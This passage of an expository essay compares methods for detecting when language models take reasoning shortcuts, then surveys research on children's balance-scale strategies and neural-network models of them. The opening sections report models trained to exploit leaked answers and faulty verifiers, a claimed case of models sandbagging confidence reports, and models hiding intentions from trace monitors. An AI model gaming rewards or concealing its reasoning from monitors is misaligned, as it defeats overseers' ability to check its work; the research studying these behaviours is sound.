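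Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested a more varied set of shortcuts. Their framework, CONFLENS, forces an answer after each step of the trace, estimates the model's confidence in it, and takes the area under the resulting curve. To estimate confidence, they look at the probabilities the model assigns to every possible first token of the answer. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, then

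confidence = Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Confidence is the entropy of the model's probability distribution over the first answer token, with the sign reversed. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so confidence is highest, at zero, when one token has all of it. A model that gives four tokens equal probability has a confidence of −1.39 (using natural logarithms), and one that gives 97% to one token and 1% to each of the others has a confidence of −0.17. The calculation doesn't require a correct answer or repeated sampling. But it covers only the first token, so confidence can be high when the answer is almost certain to begin with a 2, even if 24 and 28 are both still likely.

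Zhang and colleagues created three kinds of shortcut. In the first, they claimed in the prompt that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In the second, they disguised the answer as a question number and trained the model with RLVR until it exploited the pattern. In the third, they trained the model with a verifier that accepted any multiple of five. The table gives their AUROCs on maths problems for five ways of estimating confidence, including the entropy method.

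| Estimate of confidence | Professor's hint | Disguised answer | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Model says whether the answer will pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| Model gives a percentage | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Entropy | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

The probability of the correct answer is the best signal when the shortcut leads to that answer, but it works badly when the shortcut leads to a different one. A model trained with the faulty verifier commits early to a wrong multiple of five, so the correct answer has a low probability from the start. The AUROC of 0.100 is so far below chance that reversing the ranking would give a good detector, but people would need to know what kind of shortcut the model had learned before they knew to reverse it.

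Asking the model how confident it is mostly doesn't work. In five of the six cases, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the models tended to report less confidence when taking a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as sandbagging, meaning that the models deliberately understated their confidence. A simpler explanation is that the low ratings may be accurate. The prompts asked the model to judge whether its reasoning so far was sound and likely to lead to a correct answer, and the derivation that accompanies a copied answer is often poor.

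CONFLENS and TRACE are closer than their overall averages suggest. For disguised answers in maths, TRACE had the higher AUROC with all three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including 0.923 against 0.874 with Qwen2.5. TRACE also did slightly better on the faulty verifier with Qwen2.5. CONFLENS did better on the professor's hint, and on code problems it raised the F1 score by an average of 7.1%. Its clearest advantage is speed. With Qwen2.5, CONFLENS took 0.35 seconds per maths problem, while TRACE took 3.82 seconds because it samples eight answers at every cut. Both methods needed labelled examples in this comparison, since Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 scores on a validation set.

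### Other reasons for an early answer

A model can also reach its answer early because the question is easy for it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, without planting any shortcuts. On easy questions that mainly require recall, they could read the final answer from the network's internal activity long before it appeared in the trace. Stopping the models once confidence in the answer was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with similar accuracy, and by up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions.

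Those easy answers look like shortcuts by TRACE's standards, but the model may simply know the fact, like the child who remembers that 3 + 6 is 9. Shen and colleagues saw the same thing on a small scale, when the model committed early to its answers on some easy problems with or without a hint. An early answer shows that the model did not need the rest of the trace, but not whether the answer came from training, a quick but sound calculation or a leak.

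Comparing a model's score with its earlier score helps only if honest training doesn't change the score. As models become more competent, they can need less of their traces, so the score of an honest model that has learned a type of problem well could rise above the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the scores of models trained without loopholes stayed flat, and with another training algorithm they fell. But those models were small and the problems were hard for them, so the experiments provide little evidence about a model that has mastered its subject.

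Padding creates a related problem, because all three methods measure progress as a fraction of the trace. Suppose a model needs 300 tokens to solve a problem and stops after 400. The answer becomes available after 75% of the trace, so the TRACE score is about 0.25. Suppose RLVR then trains the model to add 2,600 tokens of needless checking. The answer is now available after 10% of the trace, and the score is about 0.9, although the strategy is the same. Wang and colleagues limited their maths responses to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for padding. In longer traces, the reward at 0% is a safer measure than the area, because padding can't change the answer a model gives before it has written anything.

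The type of question also affects the measurement. A model that guesses wherever its trace is cut off earns, on average, a quarter of the reward on a multiple-choice question with four options and half on a yes-or-no question. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on such questions relied less on their traces, and suspected that the models were guessing from the options.

TRACE also can't score a model whose shortcut leaves it with no reasoning trace to cut. When Wang and colleagues rewarded programs containing "else", their smallest model stopped writing a trace, so they had to leave it out of the results. Other shortcuts take long reasoning to reach, so they would not produce an early answer. Developers could accidentally create such cases by penalising high TRACE scores during training. Wang and colleagues expect that the model would then learn to exploit the loophole only once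 its trace was complete. They did not test this, but models have learned to hide their intentions in a similar way when developers penalised what a monitor found in their traces.

### How good the labels are

All the F1 scores and most of the AUROCs above depend on counterfactual tests to identify shortcuts, and these tests mislabel some responses. Zhang and colleagues remove the hint and call the original response a shortcut if the model now gets the problem wrong. A model that can solve 60% of the problems but copies whenever it can would still get 60% right without the hint, so the test would label 60% of its copied answers as faithful. A good detector would flag many of these responses, because the model had the answer from the start, and the researchers would count each one as a false alarm.

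The test also errs in the other direction. Suppose a model ignores hints and solves any given problem on 60% of its attempts. If it solves a problem with the hint present and the researchers rerun it once without the hint, it will fail 40% of the time, and they will label an honest solution as a shortcut.

Replacing the hint with a wrong one, as Wang and colleagues do, fixes the first of these errors but not the second, because they check only whether the model fails, and a model that works the problem out itself can also fail. A stricter rule would count a response as copied only if it repeats the wrong number. This rule would still count a model that works through the problem, gets a different number from the one in the prompt, and answers with the prompt's number anyway. That model might have reached the original answer by its own reasoning, since the original hint would not have conflicted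 with its result.

With faulty verifiers, the model does not have to try a second time, so this kind of chance failure cannot occur. But a correct answer that is also a multiple of five passes both verifiers, so it counts as faithful even if the model chose it only because it was a multiple of five.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to choose the right label. The problem gives the numbers of pupils in a year group who take maths, a language or both, and asks how many take only maths. When the prompt included the answer, disguised as a question number, the model derived 39, which is correct, in a few valid steps. Without that number, the model derived 39 again, but then wrote that "given the options typically provided in such problems" the best answer was 28, although the problem had no options. The test labels the first response a shortcut because the second one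 was wrong, yet the model did the maths correctly both times. It abandoned its correct result only when the prompt had no number to confirm it.

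## Error patterns and the balance scale

Groen thought that errors reveal little about how a child reaches a right answer. That is true of an arbitrary set of problems, but a researcher can choose problems so that each strategy produces its own pattern of right and wrong answers. Siegler did this in the 1970s with a balance scale task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had described in 1958.

The scale is a beam that pivots in the middle, with evenly spaced pegs along both arms. The experimenter holds the beam still with a pin and stacks identical weights on one peg on each side. The child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level when the pin comes out. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot, and the side with the larger product goes down. Experimenters usually don't tell the child whether she was right,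 so she has less opportunity to change her method during the test.

### Four rules and six types of problem

Siegler first interviewed children about their methods and then designed problems that would reveal those methods without an interview, as Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) recount in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*. He proposed four rules:

- Rule I: compare the numbers of weights and ignore distance.
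- Rule II: compare the numbers of weights, and compare the distances only if the numbers are equal.
- Rule III: always consider both, and guess if one side has more weights and the other has the greater distance.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

He also sorted the problems into six types. In the three simple types, the two sides differ only in weight, only in distance or in neither. In the three conflict types, one side has more weights and the other has its weights further out. Each conflict type is named for whether the beam tips towards the larger weight, tips towards the larger distance or balances. The table gives an example of each type and the percentage of correct answers that each rule predicts, using figures from *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015). "4 at 2" means four weights at distance 2.

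| Problem type | Example | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2, 3 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 at 1, 3 at 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 1, 2 at 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 3 at 2, 2 at 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

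In the conflict-distance example, there are three weights at distance 1 on the left and two weights at distance 4 on the right. The products are 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the beam tips right. A child using Rule I says left because that side has more weights. A child using Rule II also says left, because she compares distances only when the numbers of weights are equal. A child using Rule III notices the conflict and guesses, so she is right a third of the time. According to Macmillan's textbook illustration *The balance scale*, five- and six-year-olds almost always attend to the weights and ignore the distances.

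In the conflict-weight row, children using the two crudest rules get every problem right, while a child using Rule III gets only a third of them right. The crude rules succeed because the side with more weights goes down in these problems. A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III will therefore get worse at them, and will recover only when she finds a better way of combining weight and distance. Her accuracy on these problems alone would suggest a setback just when she had started to take distance seriously.

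Total scores have the same weakness. On a test with one problem of each type, a child using Rule II scores 4 out of 6. A child using Rule III also averages 4, with three points from the simple problems and a third of a point from each of the three conflict problems. If the test has four conflict-weight problems and one of every other type, Rule I scores 6 out of 9 and Rule III averages 5. A learner rewarded only for correct answers on that test would earn less on average after switching from Rule I to Rule III, even though Rule I ignores distance.

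### Matching answers to a rule

Siegler used a method called rule assessment to assign rules to children. He worked out the answer each rule gives for every problem, counted how many of a child's answers matched each rule, and assigned the child the best-matching rule if it matched often enough.

A hypothetical test has eight problems: two distance, two conflict-weight, two conflict-distance, one weight and one balance. A girl picks the larger pile on all four conflict problems and the more distant pile on both distance problems. She gets the balance problem right but says "level" on the weight problem, perhaps because her attention wandered. Rule II matches seven of her eight answers. Rule I matches five, missing her answers on the weight problem and both distance problems. Rule IV also matches five, missing her answers on the weight problem and both conflict-distance problems.

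With a cut-off of 80%, she counts as a Rule II user. With a cut-off of 90%, she fits no rule, and with 60% she fits three, although Rule II is still the best match. The method doesn't determine which cut-off is right. A strict cut-off also misses many children who use a rule but make slips. A child who follows Rule II on 80% of problems and slips on the rest has only about a 50% chance of matching it on at least seven problems out of eight.

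Rule assessment still has practical advantages. It needs no statistical model, works with a single child, and uses more information than a score because it depends on which wrong answer the child gave. But it can only assign rules that the researcher has already thought of, and this limitation turned out to matter for the balance scale.

Older children often use a rule that isn't among Siegler's four. They add the number of weights to the distance on each side and predict that the side with the larger sum will go down. The rule is physically wrong but often gives the correct answer. With three weights at distance 1 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, the sums are 4 and 6, so the child correctly predicts that the right side will go down. Adding gives the correct answer for all six problems in the table above, so a researcher who used only those problems would conclude that a child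 who adds was using Rule IV.

One balance-scale problem that separates children's strategies has four weights at distance 1 on the left and two weights at distance 3 on the right. Multiplying weight by distance gives 4 and 6, so the beam tips right. A child who compares only the weights says left, and a child who adds weight and distance gets 5 on both sides and says the beam will stay level. Each of the three possible answers points to a different method, though a child who guesses could give any of them. A researcher who recorded only whether the answer was correct could not tell the two wrong methods apart. Tests that alter problems to expose a language model's shortcut also rely on making rival strategies give different answers.

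Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues (1989) examined the problem of missing rules in *The Balance-Scale Dilemma: Either the Subject or the Experimenter Muddles Through*, scoring high school students by Siegler's original rules and by a revised version. Psychologists say a child using Rule III muddles through when weight and distance conflict, but her answers may look like guesses only because the experimenter doesn't know her rule.

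### Finding groups without a list of rules

Latent class analysis starts from the answers instead of the rules. It assumes that the children belong to a small number of unobserved groups, or latent classes, and that children in the same class have the same probability of giving each answer to each problem. If *r*ᵢ is the answer to problem *i*, then the probability of a whole set of answers is

P(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) = Σ_c P(c) × P(*r*₁ | c) × … × P(*r*ₙ | c)

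Here P(c) is the proportion of children in class c, and P(*r*ᵢ | c) is the probability that a child in that class gives answer *r*ᵢ. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, within a class, a child's answer to one problem doesn't help predict her answer to another. A computer estimates the class sizes and answer probabilities. Researchers fit models with different numbers of classes and usually choose between them with a criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises extra classes.

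A small made-up example shows how answers can reveal groups that averages hide. Half of the children in a school ignore distance and get any distance problem right 5% of the time, by accident. The other half consider distance and are right 95% of the time. Average accuracy is 50% on every distance problem, just as it would be if all the children were guessing between right and wrong with a coin. But consider two such problems together:

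| Distance problems right | Two groups | One group at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45.25% | 25% |
| One | 9.5% | 50% |
| Neither | 45.25% | 25% |

Very few children in either group get exactly one answer right. With enough children and problems, a researcher can use this kind of pattern to tell how many groups there are without specifying in advance what distinguishes them.

In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997), Jansen and van der Maas applied the method to balance scale answers from 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found rules, but some were not Siegler's, and no latent class had acquired the correct rule. They also had difficulty identifying the rules of pupils in the transitional period. They got a different result when they applied the method to a simulated neural network.

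Jansen and van der Maas (2002) followed this with a much larger study of 805 people aged 5 to 19, *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*. Children of different ages used different rules, some consistently and others not. Among children aged 11 and over, one of the most common was what the researchers call a compensation rule, a family of methods that includes adding. *Latent Class Analysis of 6 to 15-Year-Old Chinese Children's Rule Use*, which tested 457 children, also found more classes than Siegler had rules, with a six-class model fitting the answers well.

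The researcher has to infer each class's strategy from its typical answers, and another researcher might infer a different one. Latent class analysis also needs many children. Hofman and colleagues cite a simulation in which the estimated answer probabilities were very imprecise for classes of about 20, although the method still found the right number of classes and sorted the simulated children correctly.

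There is a more basic objection, which is that the children may not be using separate rules at all. Some psychologists think that every child combines weight and distance, and that children differ only in how much importance they give to each. Hofman and colleagues turned this into a formula. If Δw is the number of weights on the left minus the number on the right, and Δd is the same difference for distance, then the child judges the problem by

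θ = αΔw + (1 − α)Δd

She says "left" if θ is clearly positive, "right" if it is clearly negative, and "level" if it is within her personal threshold of zero. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the importance she gives to weight.

With a small threshold, this one formula can produce the same answers as several rules. A child with α = 1 ignores distance, which is Rule I. A child with α = 0.5 is an adder. If a child with α = 0.9 sees three weights at distance 1 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, the formula gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so she says left and gets it wrong. But when the weights are equal, only distance affects θ, and she chooses the more distant pile. Her answers match Rule II, although she doesn't follow its sequence of steps. Children whose α changed gradually could therefore appear to jump from one rule to another.

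The theories make different predictions about problems of the same type. If children follow rules, all conflict-distance problems should be about equally difficult for children using the same rule. If they weigh up the two sides, the difficulty should depend on how large the differences are. Hofman and colleagues tested this on two sets of data. Separate rules best described the answers of 779 children who had taken a paper test. A hybrid best described the answers of 808 children who had played an online game. In the hybrid, children fall into separate classes, but their answers also depend on the difference between the two products.

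The game had a 20-second limit, gave immediate feedback, and gave larger rewards for faster correct answers. Any of these might make children rely more on a rough impression and less on a rule. But the players were also younger on average than the children who took the paper test, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of age. It is still a reason not to assume that a child who uses a strategy on a written test will use the same one under time pressure.

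### Calculating the odds for each rule

A Bayesian mixture model keeps the researcher's list of strategies but replaces the cut-off with probabilities. It assumes that each person uses one strategy from the list and sometimes slips. When there are three possible answers, the one predicted by the person's strategy has probability 1 − 2ε and each of the other two has probability ε, where ε is that person's error rate.

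For a strategy that matches *k* of a person's *n* answers, the likelihood (the probability of those answers if she used that strategy) is

P(answers | strategy, ε) = (1 − 2ε)^*k* × ε^(*n* − *k*)

Return to the girl whose eight answers matched Rule II seven times and Rule I five times, and let ε be 0.1. Each match contributes a factor of 0.8 and each mismatch a factor of 0.1:

Rule II: 0.8⁷ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0210

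Rule I: 0.8⁵ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.00033

The ratio is (0.8 / 0.1)² = 64, so if the rules were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 64 to 1 in favour of Rule II. The six answers on which the two rules agree, including her slip on the weight problem, cancel out, so all the evidence comes from the two distance problems, each of which multiplies the odds by 8. Adding a hundred more weight problems would not change these odds.

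Guessing needs a different calculation, because a child who guesses can match any rule by luck. Each of the girl's four answers to conflict problems has a probability of one third under Rule III and 0.8 under Rule II, which is 2.4 times as high. The two rules agree about the other four problems, so the odds in favour of Rule II over Rule III are 2.4⁴, or about 33 to 1. If all four of Siegler's rules are equally likely at the start, the probability that the girl is using Rule II is 94%, compared with 3% for Rule III and about 1.5% each for Rules I and IV.

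These figures depend on the error rate. If ε is 0.05, the odds against Rule I are 324 to 1 instead of 64 to 1, and if it is 0.25, they are 4 to 1. Since nobody knows a child's error rate in advance, the model estimates it together with her strategy. If every value from 0 to 0.25 is equally likely beforehand, averaging over them gives odds of about 37 to 1.

A team of psychologists tested this approach on a gambling task that Jansen and two colleagues had used in 2012. The player chooses between two machines, each containing ten balls, or answers that the choice doesn't matter. Every ball gives a fixed gain, but some also carry a loss. In one problem, machine A gives 2 per ball and has one ball that loses 10, while machine B gives 4 and has five balls that lose 10. On average, A earns 2 − 1 = 1 per ball and B earns 4 − 5 = −1, so A is better. A player who looks only at the gains picks B.

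The team listed 17 strategies. One was to guess, and another was to work out the average result, as above. The other 15 were to compare the machines on one feature, such as how many balls carry a loss, and to move on to a second or third feature only if the machines were tied. As with the balance scale, the strategies lead to different answers on some of the 28 problems.

To test whether the model could recover a known strategy, the researchers simulated 255 players, 15 for each strategy. They gave the players random error rates between 0 and 0.25, except for the guessers, who needed none. The model classified 81.6% of the players correctly, compared with about 6% for picking strategies at random. When the researchers instead gave everyone an error rate of 0.05, the model classified all of them correctly. These results are good for 28 problems but optimistic, because every simulated player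 used a single strategy from the list throughout. The model was much less reliable at recovering individual error rates.

The team then reanalysed the answers of 210 children and adolescents, aged roughly 8 to 17, from the 2012 study. The most common strategy was to work out the average result, followed by strategies that started with how many balls carried a loss. On average, participants gave the answer their strategy predicted on 84% of problems. Surprisingly, older participants were less likely to work out the average.

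Latent class analysis had found six groups in these data, while the new mixture model found 15. The answers that the mixture model generated differed from the real ones on 13.5% of problems, compared with 16.7% for the latent classes. This favours the mixture model only modestly, because both models were predicting answers they had already been fitted to, and having more groups makes that easier. Nine of the 15 groups had only one to three members each, 15 people in total. The model misclassified nearly a fifth of the simulated players, so some people in these small groups may have used one of the more common strategies.

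### Missing strategies and mixed strategies

Probabilities can make a wrong classification look more trustworthy than it is. If a child adds weight and distance but the researcher has listed only Siegler's four rules, the model will assign her the one that fits best, possibly with high probability. On the six example problems in the table, that would be Rule IV.

A child may be using a strategy that isn't on the list if the model needs a high error rate to fit her answers, or if her "slips" all occur on one type of problem. Mismatches between the model's predicted answers and her real ones can be another sign. But if adding solves the problems, none of these checks will catch a child who adds, because she makes no errors.

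The model also assumes that each person uses one strategy throughout the test. Suppose a child uses Rule I for five distance problems and Rule II for five others. The two rules match her answers equally well, so the model gives them equal probability. A reader would naturally conclude that she uses one of the rules and nobody can tell which, although she actually uses both.

This is a realistic worry. Most of the children in Siegler's addition study reported at least three approaches. On the balance scale, Jansen and colleagues report that children using Rule I or the compensation rule were fairly consistent across the test, but some children alternated between Rule II and Rule III. Adults vary too. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well asked 22 university students to work out the correct rule from a series of problems and explain each prediction. The students soon realised that both weight and distance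 mattered, but before they discovered that they should multiply the two, they tried several methods, including comparisons with earlier problems, rough estimates of distance and numerical rules that worked only in some cases.

A mixture model can account for switching if it lets the strategy depend on the type of problem or change during the test, but the same answers must then support more conclusions. Two distance problems may be enough to distinguish Rule I from Rule II in a child who uses only one of them, but they can't show how often a child who switches uses each rule.

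### How response times changed the rules

If two strategies always give the same answers, a child's answers can't show which one the child used. Van der Maas and Jansen therefore analysed solution times as well as answers in *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task* (2003). They gave a computerised version of the task to 191 people aged 6 to 22 and used Siegler's rules to make predictions about their solution times.

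One prediction was that young adults would be slower than children on some problems. With four weights at distance 2 against two at distance 3, a child using Rule I only has to see that four is more than two. An adult using Rule IV has to calculate 4 × 2 and 2 × 3 and compare the results. Both answer correctly, but the adult's better method takes longer. The data supported the predictions. This is fairly strong evidence for the rules, since Siegler had designed them to explain people's answers rather than how long they took, and adults would ordinarily be faster.

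The response times also showed that Rule II needed changing. Children classified under Rule II took unexpectedly long on conflict problems, but a child who follows Siegler's version should answer them quickly, because she has no reason to look at the distances when the numbers of weights differ. Van der Maas and Jansen concluded that these children always notice the distances but don't always use them correctly. The revised rule produces the same answers as the old one, but it describes a child who has noticed the conflict and can't yet resolve it, which is much closer to Rule III.

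Response times also helped to separate two versions of the compensation rule, adding and what psychologists call the buggy rule. A child using the buggy rule imagines moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time and removing one weight with each move. She stops when the two sides have equal weights or equal distances, then compares whichever still differs. For three weights at distance 1 against two at distance 4, one move leaves two weights at distance 2 against two at distance 4, so she says the beam will tip towards the more distant pile.

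Every move takes away one weight and adds one unit of distance, so the sum of weight and distance stays the same. The buggy rule therefore gives the same answer as adding on every conflict problem, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from errors alone. But the number of moves equals the smaller of the two differences between the sides, in weight or in distance, so some problems should take longer than others, much as counting on from the larger of two numbers takes longer when the smaller one is increased. Van der Maas and Jansen's analysis of response times supported the buggy rule and not adding. They also found that people took longer when their answers were inconsistent with their rule, which suggests that at least some of these answers were not just careless slips.

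### Bugs in subtraction

Children also make orderly errors in written arithmetic. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued that many pupils who get subtraction wrong are faithfully following a procedure with a small fault, which they called a bug, as in a computer program. One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another is to borrow ten for the units column but forget to reduce the tens.

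For 52 − 17, a pupil with the first bug works out 7 − 2 = 5 in the units and 5 − 1 = 4 in the tens, and writes 45. A pupil who forgets to reduce the tens works out 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4, and also writes 45. The correct answer is 35, so a teacher can see that 45 is wrong but not which bug caused it. If she changes the problem to 53 − 17, the first pupil writes 44 and the second writes 46. Neither bug affects problems that need no borrowing, such as 58 − 17, so both pupils would get full marks on a test made up of such problems.

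## Whether a neural network has distinct strategies to find

Rule assessment, latent class analysis and mixture models all assume that there are separate strategies to find. Bayes' rule, as used so far, does too, because it divides probability among strategies as if exactly one had produced the answer. The assumption is plausible for a child who says she counted, but a neural network answers by multiplying and adding many numbers, and nothing in its design separates one strategy from another. Psychologists encountered this problem in the late 1980s, when a small network seemed to learn the balance scale task by passing through Siegler's rules.

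### A network that learned in stages

James McClelland published the network in 1989, and McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, explain how it works. It has 20 input units, one for each number of weights from one to five on each side and one for each distance from one to five on each side. Two hidden units receive only the information about weight, and two others receive only the information about distance. All four send signals to two output units, which stand for "left side down" and "right side down". Each hidden or output unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of the connections they arrive through, adds them up with a constant, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

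activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

If one output exceeds the other by more than 0.333, that side counts as the network's answer. Otherwise the answer counts as "level".

The connections start with small random strengths. During training, the network receives the correct answer to each problem, and the learning procedure adjusts every connection in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the error. The training list contained all 625 combinations of weights and distances, but problems with equal distances appeared five or ten times each, on the assumption that children have more experience with differences in weight.

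After every 100 training problems, the network took a test of 24 problems, four of each of Siegler's types. Excluding an early period, its answers fitted one of the four rules on 85% of tests, while about 90% of children gave answers that fitted one. At first the network answered "level" to every problem, and then it behaved like a child using Rule I. After a brief, unstable Rule II period, its answers to conflict problems varied and sometimes met the standard for Rule IV.

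No part of the network contains a rule. The apparent jumps come partly from the cut-off below which a gap between the outputs counts as the answer "level". Suppose the gap on a distance problem grows steadily during training, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first three gaps count as "level" and the fourth counts as the correct answer, so a gradual change looks like a sudden discovery that distance matters.

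Learning also speeds up by itself. Information about distance passes through two connections in a row, so its effect on the output depends roughly on the product of their strengths. Raising one strength by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the product when both are 0.1, but adds 0.1 when both are 1. The learning procedure makes larger adjustments where they have more effect, so the connections change slowly at first and then quickly. In one run, the connections for distance were already growing late in the Rule I period, when the network's answers did not yet depend on distance.

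McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge that the stages depend on their assumptions that the network gets extra practice with weight and has separate hidden units for weight and distance. The network therefore shows that gradual learning can produce rule-like stages, but not that children learn this way.

### The argument over latent classes

In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, Jansen and van der Maas found that latent class models fitted pupils' answers but not the simulated network's, and concluded that rules could not characterise the network's behaviour. Children and the network had scored almost equally under rule assessment, so that method had not detected the difference.

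Latent class models probably fit poorly because they give all members of a class the same probability of each answer. If a network gradually becomes sensitive to distance, its probabilities change slightly throughout training and don't form natural groups. The good fit for the pupils is weaker evidence, because a few classes can also approximate continuous variation among children, especially on a short test.

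The argument resumed ten years later over a different kind of network. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling cognitive development on balance scale phenomena*, had used networks that add hidden units as they learn, and reported a better fit to children's data than any earlier model. Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, applied latent class analysis to networks of this kind. This time the analysis found rules, including some that children use and others that had never appeared in people. The networks also seemed unable to learn to multiply weight by distance.

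In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) replied that latent class analysis tends to produce small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, even with artificial data. They recommended discounting such classes, which would remove some of the evidence that the networks had learned strange rules. They also objected that looking only for rules makes researchers overlook behaviour that rules don't explain.

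In their answer, *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* (2007), van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen reported new simulations in which latent class analysis detected small classes reliably. They also denied that rule assessment was a better alternative, because it is close to a very restricted latent class analysis. In rule assessment, the researcher fixes the classes and their expected answers in advance instead of estimating them from the data. The later simulation that Hofman and colleagues cite partly supports both sides. Latent class analysis sorted small classes correctly but gave imprecise estimates of their answer probabilities, which a researcher needs to work out which rule a class is using.

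The results can also depend on how a researcher sets up the analysis. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, re-examined a study in which children took similar tests before and after a series of distance problems. The original analysis estimated separate classes for the two tests, and the share of children in the Rule II class fell from 39% to 32%, although the children's scores had improved. When Schapiro and McClelland used the same classes for both tests, the share rose, from 39% to 50% with the first test's classes and from 24% to 32% with the second's.

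The usual test for Rule IV doesn't require multiplication, so it can't be used to test the charge that networks can't learn to multiply. Dandurand and Shultz (2009), in *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, point out that adding weight and distance solves all but 52 of the 200 conflict problems on a five-peg scale. On a typical 24-problem test, a solver who adds would get all 12 simple problems and about 9 of the 12 conflict problems right, for a total of about 21, which is above the Rule IV pass mark of 20.

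Dandurand and Shultz then built a system that did solve the problems requiring multiplication. One network learned from examples, and another could use a multiplication rule that the researchers supplied to imitate a science lesson. A third network estimated how reliable the first one's answer was, and the system switched to the network with the rule when this estimate was low. The system passed through all four of Siegler's stages. Its designers had built in its two distinct strategies and the way of choosing between them.

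### Graded weighting in children

A network without rules can look as though it has them, and the same may be true of children who take weight and distance into account by degrees. Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson collected evidence for this graded weighting by having people adjust the weight on one side until they thought the scale would balance. Between the ages of 9 and 20, these adjustments became more sensitive to distance. McClelland and Jenkins caution that this could mean that each person relied more on distance or that more people relied on it at all. Averages cannot distinguish between these explanations, just as they could not distinguish how often children count from how fast they count.

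Jansen and van der Maas looked for sudden change within a single session. They gave 314 children aged 6 to 10 a series of problems with five weights on each side, in which the difference in distance grew from one peg to five and then shrank again. A child with a fixed, graded sensitivity to distance should start answering correctly at some difference and stop at the same one as the difference shrinks. A child who suddenly grasps that distance matters should keep answering correctly at smaller differences, perhaps to the end of the series. Jansen and van der Maas took such persistence as a sign that children jump from Rule I to Rule II.

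McClelland's original network did not show this persistence because nothing in it changed during a test. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and a simple form of attention. After each answer, their network slightly adjusted how strongly it responded to weight and to distance, so that its outputs would favor that answer more strongly.

| Pattern as the difference grows and shrinks | Children | Original network | Extended network |
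|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the difference where it started | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| Persists for a while, then stops | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Persists to the end | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |

Most of the remaining children and network tests followed Rule I or Rule II throughout. Schapiro and McClelland chose their additions with these data in mind and tried several alternatives, so the match is not an independent prediction. But it shows that a system without rules can produce the persistence that Jansen and van der Maas took as evidence of a jump.

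Children still made large jumps more often than the network. Among children who began with the score expected from Rule I and then improved, 57% ended between the Rule I and Rule II scores, and 43% reached or passed the Rule II score. For the network, 89% of such improvements ended between the two scores.

Solution times are also evidence that some older children use rules. Schapiro and McClelland concede that their network could give the same answers as a child who imagines moving the weights peg by peg, but that it would not predict that the child takes longer when there are more moves to make. Van der Maas and Jansen had found such delays.

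In 2015, Hofman and colleagues found that separate rules best fitted a paper test and a hybrid best fitted an online game. They also checked more directly whether children differ only by degree, by estimating α, the importance of weight relative to distance, for each child. If children differ only by degree, the values should form a single hump. On the paper test, 36% of children had an α of 1, meaning that they went by weight alone on conflict problems, and most of the others were spread around 0.5. In the game, only 4% had an α of 1.

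This suggests that the paper test captured two kinds of children. However, each estimate rested on only 12 conflict problems. An α somewhat below 1 often predicts the same answers as an α of exactly 1, so some of the 36% may have given distance a little importance.

The rules also described some children much better than others. On the paper test, the model assigned children to the Rule I class with an average probability of 95%, but to the adding class with only 65%. In the game, the average was around 60% for all four classes, and none of the classes clearly matched a known rule.

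### How language models add

Researchers can look inside a language model, which psychologists can't do with a child. One technique is activation patching, in which they run the model on one problem, replace part of its internal activity with activity recorded on another, and see how the answer changes. If replacing a component's activity changes the answer a lot, the model was using that component.

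Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied this to four models, including GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, as they answered problems such as 226 − 68. They traced most of the computation to individual neurons, units that each produce a single number. About 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, in each of the middle and late layers were enough for a model to answer most problems correctly.

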